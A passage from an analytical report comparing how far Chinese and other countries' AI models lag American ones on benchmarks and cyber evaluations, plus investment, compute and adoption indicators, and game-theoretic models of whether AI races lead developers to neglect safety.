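In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported the smallest gap it had recorded. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, a difference of about 3%. In late November, Ahmed reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. The American model's 38% lead was more than twice Fable 5's lead over GLM-5.2 in June.

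Neither figure is good evidence of a change in the lag. As leading models approach a test's maximum score, the percentage gap shrinks even if the models behind them don't catch up. On ARC-AGI, for example, a Chinese model that stayed 10 ECI points behind would score 24% lower than an American model at 160 ECI points but only 4% lower than one at 170. Leading scores on LiveBench were already above 80, so some of the fall from 15% to 3% may have the same cause. The ranking also included only three Chinese models out of 15.

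The two Artificial Analysis leads come from different scales because the firm changed its method between June and November. The new version may separate strong models better, or it may give more weight to skills in which Chinese models are weak. The "nine months" in Ahmed's headline is an estimate of how far Chinese models may fall behind under pressure from export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, not a measured lag.

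Ahmed also gives a figure of six to seven months, which he attributes to Epoch and presents as a general gap. The figure is Barry's result for cyber security, where GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. It does not measure how long Z.ai will need to match a newer model such as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Hacking skills

Estimates of the gap agree more closely for cyber ability than for general ability. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

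UK AISI also gave the models a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been the best hacking model even when new. The lag may therefore be longer on long tasks, though UK AISI considers this evidence weaker because it has few such networks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used 291 tasks and found a lag of 5.7 months between open and closed models.

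Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April, about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, which makes the gap five to six months if measured from that date. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and two models can share an ability without being equally good at it, but the gap is consistent with the other cyber results.

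### Why the scale changes the answer

Stanford HAI's AI Index concludes that American and Chinese models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). On the ECI, however, no Chinese model has led at any time since 2023. The AI Index relies on Arena's votes, which don't distinguish well between strong models when the questions are easy.

By scaling01's calculations, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index but about five months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is good at both. Using the past relationship between the two indexes, scaling01 predicted an ECI score of 158.3 for K3, but the preliminary score from actual benchmark results was 155.5. At 14 points a year, that 2.8-point difference equals almost two and a half months of progress.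 Both estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that K3 is stronger at the tasks Artificial Analysis favours than at others.

Chinese models have shown this unevenness before. In CAISI's November 2025 tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on a university mathematics competition and GPT-5 scored 92%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%.

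The measured lag depends as much on whether a benchmark's questions are public as on their subject. Tveit Ihle sets a series of score thresholds for each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 such intervals, open models currently lag closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

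Developers of open models probably train on material close to the public questions. If so, the private figure is more accurate, and the lag in ordinary work may be even longer. But the private figure could be too high for several reasons. Testers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host makes a model perform worse. OpenAI had access to most of the FrontierMath problems, which may have raised its scores. The private set also contains all of the reasoning benchmarks, so the figure may partly reflect Chinese developers being weaker at reasoning.

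### Whether the lag is shrinking

The best argument that the lag is shrinking comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras (early chatbots, reasoning models and agents) and measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview in the reasoning era and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 in the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

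The halving depends on which model the comparison starts from. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it. If the comparison starts from GPT-5.2, the time open models needed to catch up fell by less than a third. The comparison also measures open models rather than Chinese ones, since Meta's Llama 3.1 closed the first gap. Cloutier and colleagues admit that they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although K3 beats it on their combined score.

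UK AISI also found that the lag in hacking skills is shrinking. It was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in mid-2026. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the technology executive Srinivas Padmanabhuni said the lag had fallen from ten months to four and would soon disappear, but he was comparing the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

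Other evidence suggests that the lag has grown. Tveit Ihle finds that it was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has increased since. CAISI's April 2026 chart shows a widening gap, but the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly constant one at the same time, as The Decoder noted.

The gap in ECI scores widens and narrows within a year as one country's companies and then the other's release strong models, which may explain why these trends conflict.

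| Date | Leading Chinese model | Leading American model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 145.3 | Grok 4, 147.4 | 2 |
| December 2025 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | 9 |
| Late April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 11 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, 155.5 | Claude Fable 5, 160 | 4 to 5 |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's data to December 2025, the third from its September 2026 edition and the last from scaling01's calculations, so small differences between rows mean little. The swings are too large for revisions alone to explain. Anyone who measured from July 2025 to April 2026 would conclude that China was falling too far behind to compete, but measuring from April to July 2026 would suggest that it was about to catch up.

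Over several years, the lag has not clearly shrunk or grown. The average of seven months up to 2025, CAISI's estimate of eight months in April and the ECI's of about five in July all fall within the range Epoch had already found. For general capability in the second half of 2026, the evidence best supports a lag of about five to nine months. Lags of one or two months appear only on scales that favour the tasks Chinese models do best. For hacking, the evidence better supports four to seven months. The lag in general capability has not been measured since September, so the widening reported in November may be real but is not yet established.

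### Rates of progress

China's best companies are improving about as fast as OpenAI. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Z.ai was gaining 16.2 ECI points a year, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. Anthropic was improving fastest, at 25 points a year, or 18.1 without Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected partners. These rates give no reason to expect China to catch up.

A country's measured rate of progress depends heavily on the dates chosen. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the leading Chinese score in the table rose by about 10 points and the leading American score by about 13. The top Chinese scores did not rise in the second half of 2025. Qwen3-235B Thinking scored 145.3 in July, Kimi K2 Thinking 145.1 in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 144.6 in December. Epoch later raised V3.2's score by almost 2 points, but China's progress in those months would still be slow. China then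 gained about 10 points in seven months, faster than the American frontier's usual 14 a year.

On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese companies had been improving faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, and scaling01 projected from trend lines that they would take the lead in late 2027. The same method applied to the ECI gave no date for China to catch up. Distillation may explain part of the faster progress, but companies that are behind also benefit from knowing which methods have already worked.

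These rates also affect how long the present American lead will last. K3 matched American models released about five months earlier, but scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 only in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. The forecast lag is longer because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, and the models K3 matched came before it. The forecast is more relevant to a government that wants to know how long it has before others can obtain today's most dangerous abilities, though it relies on trends that one strong release could change.

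### Europe and other countries

France's Mistral AI gives the best available comparison for continental Europe. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scores 134.9 in Epoch AI's data, while OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scores 146.8. At 14 points a year, the 12-point gap equals about ten months of progress. The gap is about eight months if measured from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, which has a similar score of 136.6 in a later edition of the data.

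The uncertainty is much greater than for the leading Chinese models. The 90% interval for Mistral Medium 3 runs from 124.9 to 136.5. At the bottom of that range, it would be slightly worse than the first version of GPT-4, which was then 26 months old. Mistral was probably behind China too, because DeepSeek-R1 had scored 139.3 in January 2025. scaling01 leaves Europe out of the comparison, arguing that it has the money and talent but has shown no "meaningful interest in competing seriously". One model from May 2025 cannot confirm that judgment about Europe's intentions or show where Mistral stands at the end of 2026.

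Britain's position depends almost entirely on whether Google DeepMind counts as British. If it does, Britain briefly led the world in late 2025. By July 2026, according to scaling01, Google had fallen behind the leading Chinese companies on the Artificial Analysis index, which would put Britain third. If DeepMind counts as American, no British company has set a record on the ECI since September 2024.

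None of these lag estimates covers South Korea or the Gulf states. Developers there, including LG in South Korea and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, publish open-weight models. In late May 2026, the best open-weight model in Epoch's data was Kimi K2.6, which scored about 8 points below the leading model. Any Korean, Gulf or French open-weight model that Epoch had scored by then was therefore at least that far behind.

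## Comparing investment, computing power, research and use

Figures for investment, computing power, research and use cover far more countries than benchmark scores, which describe models that already exist. Some also give early signs of what a country's companies will release next. But these figures mislead more easily than benchmark scores, because each measures only one stage of making and using AI.

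### The order in which the indicators move

Investment usually rises first, followed by computing power, capability and then adoption. A company raises money, buys or rents chips, waits for a data centre to open, and spends months training and testing a model before releasing it for other firms and households to use. Revenue from customers then helps pay for more chips. If a country's companies double their chip orders this year, its best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index may not reflect the increase until next year or later.

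Research has no fixed place in this order. A paper may set out a method years before anyone builds a strong model with it, or it may describe a model that is already on sale. Patents mostly reflect past work. The latest full year of patent data is 2024, and most AI patents are not cited by a later patent for two or three years.

Among the early indicators, computing power is the easiest to convert into a time gap between countries. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At the end of 2025, it was equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of measurement. At that growth rate, a country one year behind the leader would have about 30% of the leader's capacity.

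*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in March 2025 and China about 15%. That five-to-one ratio corresponds to a lag of about 16 months, but Chinese models were only about five to nine months behind in the second half of 2026. The dates differ and both figures are rough, but they suggest that Chinese companies get more out of their chips than a simple count would imply. Distillation may be part of the reason.

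### The figures side by side

Most figures below come from Stanford HAI. The adoption figures come from national statistics offices, Eurostat and Microsoft. A dash marks a place the source does not cover.

| Indicator | United States | China | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of known AI supercomputer performance, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Data centres, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | At least 1,461 | 523 |
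| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | – | $4.5 billion (2024) |
| State investment in AI | $20.4 billion in contracts and grants, 2013–2024 | About $184 billion from state venture funds, 2000–2023 | – | – |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 | 8 (Germany) | 9 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 3.0% (all Europe) | About 0.3% |
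| AI researchers and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | – | At least 120,500 | 34,370 |
| Firms using AI, late 2025 | About 18% | – | 20% | 23% |
| Working-age people using AI, second half of 2025 | About 28% | About 16% | About 44% (France) | About 39% |

**Computing power.** Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list of AI supercomputers covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese companies reveal little about theirs. The number of data centres is a worse measure because it counts a small server building the same as a vast training site. Germany and Britain, for example, each have more data centres than China.

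The private investment figure covers money that goes into AI start-ups. It leaves out what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on data centres from their own revenue, as well as most Chinese state money. According to Quartz, the AI Index warns that the figure significantly understates China's total spending because government guidance funds invest heavily in companies there.

Chinese state money probably does not close the investment gap with the United States, however. American private investment exceeded China's by $273.5 billion in 2025 alone. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Chinese state venture funds invested about $184 billion in AI firms over more than two decades. The American government spent far less, putting $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

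Epoch AI chooses notable models by hand, looking for those that advance the state of the art, matter historically or attract many citations. The count depends partly on how often companies release models. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, though Anthropic's best models were stronger.

Year-to-year changes are even less reliable. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15 in 2024, but Stanford HAI says the number of new models fell in every major region in 2025. The two conflict because the doubling comes from comparing totals from two editions. Epoch keeps adding older models to its list, so the 2024 total published last year is now too low.

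China's share of the 100 most cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while America's fell from 64 to 46. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each. The bigger problem is that citations reflect university research more than the work of the companies building the best models, which now contribute few of these papers. Industry wrote 19 of the top 100 in 2022 and six in 2024, even as its share of notable models rose to 92%.

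**Patents.** A patent shows that a patent office accepted a claim to an invention, and offices differ in what they accept. Of China's AI patents, 44% have never received a citation from a later patent, compared with 19% of America's. American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024. But the United States held a much larger share of patents a decade ago, and older patents have had more time to collect citations. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country, so citations exaggerate America's influence in some respects and China's in others.

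Zeki, the firm that supplies the data on AI researchers, does not cover China, so its data cannot show whether China or the United States has more. The data are more useful for comparing Europe with the United States. Eight EU countries and Britain together have about 155,000 AI researchers and inventors, 70% of the American total, but they produced two notable models in 2025, compared with 50 in the United States. A shortage of researchers is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Europe's much smaller share of computing power is a more likely explanation.

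Small changes in a survey question can shift measured AI adoption more than a year of growth does. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When it asked instead about use in any business function, about 18% said yes. Eurostat's 20% figure for EU firms leaves out those with fewer than ten employees, which tend to use less AI.

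Estimates of individual use differ even more. Microsoft's figure of about 16% for China relies on data from its own products, adjusted for people who use something else. China's official internet information centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 37% of the whole population. Microsoft has little data on the use of Chinese apps, and the Chinese count includes people who have barely tried AI. Neither figure measures how much work people do with AI.

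### Export controls and rented chips

Since October 2022 the United States has barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has several times changed which chips the rules cover. Chinese companies have responded by using weaker Nvidia chips, buying from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and stockpiling, smuggling and renting chips.

Chinese companies can get around a ban on chip exports by renting chips that stay abroad. A company can pay for time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data there and bring home a trained model. Rules on these rentals tightened in 2026. Losing a rental contract cuts a company's computing power at once, whereas a ban on sales takes effect gradually because companies keep the chips they already own. National statistics would hardly show the loss, because a count of chips by location assigns the rented ones to Malaysia both before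 and after.

The effect on any one company depends on how much it rents. Suppose a developer has 60,000 advanced chips, a third of them rented abroad, and plans a three-month training run on all of them. Without the rented chips, the same run would take four and a half months. The delay could be longer if the company has to move its software to another kind of chip. The company could shorten the delay by using chips that now serve customers, but that would reduce adoption and revenue.

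In the clearest reported case of a delay, DeepSeek postponed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the Financial Times in August 2025. The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. This suggests that Chinese chips could not yet fully replace Nvidia's, though it is only one case, and unfamiliar software may have caused as much of the trouble as the chips themselves.

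Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that by June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan had released LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. A company can therefore train a competitive model on Chinese chips, but this does not show that China can make enough of them to match the American frontier. The nine-month forecast Ahmed reported is weak evidence about chips in particular, because it also reflects the crackdown on distillation.

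### What "AI Plus" would count

China's main plan for AI adoption is "AI Plus". In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for the "penetration rate" of new intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan also aims for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

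The plan does not define the penetration rate or say whether it refers to people, households, firms or devices sold. Suppose 70% of adults own a phone with a built-in AI assistant, but only one owner in ten uses the assistant every week. The country would meet a target based on ownership even though only 7% of adults were regular users. It could reach the target largely by waiting for people to replace their old phones.

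Comparing the 70% target with Eurostat's 20% of firms would be a mistake, because the target is a goal for an undefined group, while Eurostat's figure is a survey result for firms of a certain size. The target does show where Chinese officials want local governments and state companies to direct their effort. Progress towards it will give some indication of the speed of adoption once the government publishes results with a fixed definition, preferably one based on regular use.

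### A composite ranking and its weights

Composite indices try to avoid the faults of single indicators by averaging many of them. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is one of the best documented. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe how it compared 36 countries on 42 indicators. For each indicator, the country with the highest value gets 100, the lowest gets 0, and the rest fall in proportion:

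score = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The tool averages these scores within eight "pillars" and then averages the pillars. Four senior members of the AI Index team proposed weights, and the tool uses the median.

| Pillar | Weight in the total |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% |
| Economy | 22.9% |
| Infrastructure | 17.1% |
| Policy and governance | 11.4% |
| Responsible AI | 5.7% |
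| Education | 5.7% |
| Public opinion | 5.7% |
| Diversity | 2.9% |

None of the indicators measures how capable a country's models are. The number of notable models comes closest, but it makes up only 3.67% of the total score, slightly less than internet speed at 3.71%. Passing an AI law also raises a country's score, whether the law speeds up development or slows it down.

In the 2023 data, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and Britain 27.21. Adjusting for population puts Luxembourg first with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. Luxembourg has never produced a frontier model, but it does well on measures such as hiring and the movement of AI workers into the country.

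The choice of weights can change whether the United States or China ranks higher. Suppose an index has only two indicators, notable models in 2025 and patents granted in 2024, and the lowest country has none of either. The United States scores 100 for models and 16 for patents, while China scores 60 for models and 100 for patents.

| Weight on models | Weight on patents | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
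| 50% | 50% | 58 | 80 |
| 68% | 32% | 73 | 73 |
| 90% | 10% | 92 | 64 |

China leads unless models get more than about two thirds of the weight. Stanford's tool weights these two indicators 9 to 8, which would put China ahead 79 to 61. The United States leads the full ranking because of the other 40 indicators. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the weights and let users change them. They also warn that small changes can reorder the countries below the top few, whose scores are close.

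The scoring formula makes it hard to judge speed, because a country can grow quickly and still lose points if the leader grows faster. Chinese private investment rose 60% from 2023 to 2025, from $7.76 billion to $12.4 billion, while American investment rose from $67.2 billion to $285.9 billion. Assuming the lowest country has no private investment, China's investment score falls from about 12 to about 4.

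*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and trimmed the list of indicators. The United States rose to 78.60 and China fell to 36.95, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. India took third place from Britain, which dropped to fifth. Some of these changes may reflect the new list of indicators or the relative scoring, so China's three-point drop is poor evidence that its AI development slowed.

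### Which Chinese advantages matter at the frontier

Qian argues that people who say China is winning often point to things that contribute little to frontier progress. In her view, they confuse ambitions with achievements, resources with usable capability, and a few striking examples with the whole country. She examines China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data.

Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI. Qian adds that leading Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have too few chips for researchers to test many ideas.

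Her figures describe people who had already settled in the United States and don't show how many younger researchers now choose to stay in China. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. These findings can both be true, because a country that keeps its existing researchers but attracts few new ones will have a strong workforce for some years before the loss shows. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, which could equally be a sign of how much a small Chinese team can do.

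China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it. Cheap power helps Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but it cannot make up for their shortage of chips and memory, which Qian considers the main limit. Her argument is strong as long as chips remain scarcer than power. If Chinese factories could make good chips in large numbers, spare electricity would become much more valuable.

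Qian argues that China's large population and extensive surveillance do not give it the data advantage people often assume. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and companies such as WeChat's owner do not let outsiders collect what users post, so companies in both countries train largely on the same internet. General web text also matters less than it did. She cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, will fall from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026. Over the same period, post-training, which teaches specific skills with specialised data and practice tasks, is projected to rise from about 5% to 55%. China's industry for such specialised data is still young.

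She puts commercial success, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy in a separate group, because they come after development.

Gul argues the opposite, citing the number of capable Chinese developers. He describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. They include a hedge fund's side project (DeepSeek), a university spin-off (Z.ai) and the phone maker Xiaomi. If one or two fail, others can take their place, and a surprise could come from a company that nobody abroad was watching.

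A country's frontier depends on its best company, so having many developers can help. Suppose each of three American companies has a 20% chance of finding an important new method in a given year, and each of 30 Chinese companies has a 3% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 49% in the United States and 60% in China. But the Chinese companies share a limited supply of chips. If that cuts each one's chance to 1%, China's total falls to 26%. The companies also watch and copy one another, so their attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes.

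Some of Gul's evidence is about popularity. Xiaomi's models accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, within a year of their launch, and LongCat 2.0 reached the site's top three. Customers there choose partly on price, so a cheap model can rank high without being the most capable. ByteDance's video generator, Seedance, which he also cites, is better evidence of technical strength, though in a specialised field.

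Qian is more convincing about the frontier, since different Chinese companies have held the national lead and none has overtaken the best American model on the Epoch index. Gul's argument matters more for forecasts based on one company's troubles. A delay at DeepSeek is weak evidence about China's progress if Moonshot AI or Alibaba can release a stronger model in the meantime.

### What to track for any country

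1. The computing power its companies can use, including rented chips abroad, and how fast it is growing.
2. Total spending by its largest AI developers, including money from their own revenue and from the state.
3. The score and release date of its best model.
4. The number of its companies with a model less than six months behind the national best. If there is only one, a single failure can stall the country.
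5. How many AI researchers arrive and leave each year, especially recent graduates.
6. The share of people and firms that use AI every week, from a survey that keeps its questions the same.

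## Whether competition makes developers neglect safety: models and an experiment

Cutting safety work may help a developer beat a rival, but it also raises the risk of causing a disaster that would harm the developer too. Competition therefore doesn't automatically lead to neglect. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out when it does. Their models show which features of a race make neglecting safety advantageous, but they can't show how companies or governments behave in practice.

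### The basic model

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely, whatever precautions the losers took.

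A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and would then expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays when

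*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the follower has no reason to overtake. A leader that is ahead by *e* or more can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Either halving enmity or doubling the lead raises safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's plan for using a lead, but the more hostile the rivals are, the larger the lead must be to reach the same level of safety.

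To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues assume that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. A larger µ means that capability matters more to the result and risk-taking matters less. With two teams, µ = 2 and enmity 1, a lead of Δ has probability density (2 − Δ)/2, so the chance of disaster is

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12, or about 42%.

In a quarter of races the leader is ahead by at least 1 and is completely safe. In the other three quarters the chance of disaster averages 56%.

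Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate the general formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, and it gives the same 5/12. They use the model to study a promise by every company to give away part of its profits if it wins. If all the companies pledged half the prize to causes they valued as highly as winning, their effective enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. Governments would find such a promise harder to make, because military advantage is difficult to share and a winner might be powerful enough to break its word.

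### When information about rivals is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams can take more risks when they know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
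| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 82% | 73% |

When two teams know nothing about their capabilities, a small cut in safety isn't worthwhile. In the case in the top row, a team that cuts its safety by 0.1 improves its chance of winning by only about 5 percentage points, because the cut changes the winner only if the teams are almost equal in capability. The extra risk of disaster cancels out that gain. If the teams know they are exactly equal, the same cut turns a tie into a certain win, so each team keeps cutting its safety below the other's until neither takes any precautions.

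A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. In the bottom row, where capability matters little, both teams will almost certainly think they are weak, and showing each team the other's position makes the race somewhat safer.

Public comparisons of American and Chinese models, such as CAISI's, provide this kind of information. In the basic model with high enmity, both countries would become less careful if they learned that they were almost level.

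That result depends on the rule that the team with the slightest edge always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) replaces this rule with a contest in which a higher score only improves a team's chances. A race is decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. In a very decisive race, public information is more dangerous than private information, as in the basic model. When luck plays a larger part, public information is often safer, because cutting corners improves a team's chances less and teams that learn they are far apart compete less fiercely.

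AI development so far looks more like the case in which taking the lead is less decisive. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's brief lead in late 2025 gave Google no permanent advantage. The basic model would fit better if a small lead could start an intelligence explosion that rivals had no time to join.

In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan summarises, two firms choose how fast to advance. Keeping to a slower pace is harder when capabilities are hidden, because each firm has reason to fear that the other is secretly speeding up. So although knowing a rival's position can encourage a firm to rush at the last minute in a single close contest, it can also help to prevent a longer race.

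Emery and colleagues change another assumption by letting the losers' precautions affect the risk. This fits AI better, since a country in second place can still release a dangerous model. The more the losers' precautions matter, the higher the risk, because losers tend to be weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and because each team is tempted to rely on the other's safety work instead of doing its own.

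### Close races between states

In the basic model with public information, danger is greatest when the teams are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a close race between two states can instead be safer than a lopsided one. In its model, the states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well.

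If the states are moderately hostile, or the state that is behind (the follower) has little chance of winning, the follower waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. If the states are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version because it has no better way to win. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the follower no longer needs to gamble. The leader may also take more risks when it faces a follower willing to gamble.

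China looks like a capable follower, with AI systems about five to nine months behind American ones. In this model, whether that is dangerous depends on how bad China's leaders think an American victory would be. If they think it would be almost as bad as a catastrophe, a policy that slowed China without taking it out of the race could make it more reckless. Stafford and colleagues give Britain as the opposite case, because it would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon.

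Safety research can also backfire in their model, because a state may use a safer technology more readily. In an example with low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the follower holds back. Above 20%, neither state deploys anything until the follower catches up, and then both use a weaker version. Research that lowered the chance of disaster per attempt from just above 17% to just below it would therefore raise the overall risk. Larger improvements still help, because beyond a certain point every further gain in safety lowers the overall risk.

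### Short races and long ones

The models so far leave out the income developers earn during the race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study a race of many rounds in which developers earn a little each round and the first to finish wins a large prize. Unsafe developers work *v* times as fast as safe ones and save the cost of precautions, but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback. Developers tend to copy whichever approach has been earning more.

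When the prize is large and near, the income from each round hardly matters. Two safe developers then share the prize. Two unsafe developers share it *v* times as fast, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − *p*. Averaged over time, both do better by being safe if 1 > *v*(1 − *p*), which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, both gain from safety whenever the chance of a setback is above 33%.

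Safety spreads among developers only at a much higher level of danger. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If a developer is equally likely to face either kind of rival, safety pays better only if 1 > 3*v*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

At the same speed advantage, this threshold is 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers would all be better off if they all developed safely, but unsafe development takes over. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would help in this range.

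When the chance of a setback is below 33%, unsafe development is better for the developers on average, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm. But they measure welfare only by the developers' payoffs, which leaves out harm to everyone else. A company might accept a 20% chance of a setback even if the public would not.

The result changes when the prize takes many rounds to win. In one example, a developer can earn up to 4 in each round and the final prize is 10,000. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 a round. If it takes a million rounds, the prize averages 0.01 a round, so the income from each round matters more. Then, if unsafe work carries enough risk of a setback or of being caught, safe developers tend to do better, and so do those who start safe and copy their rival's last move.

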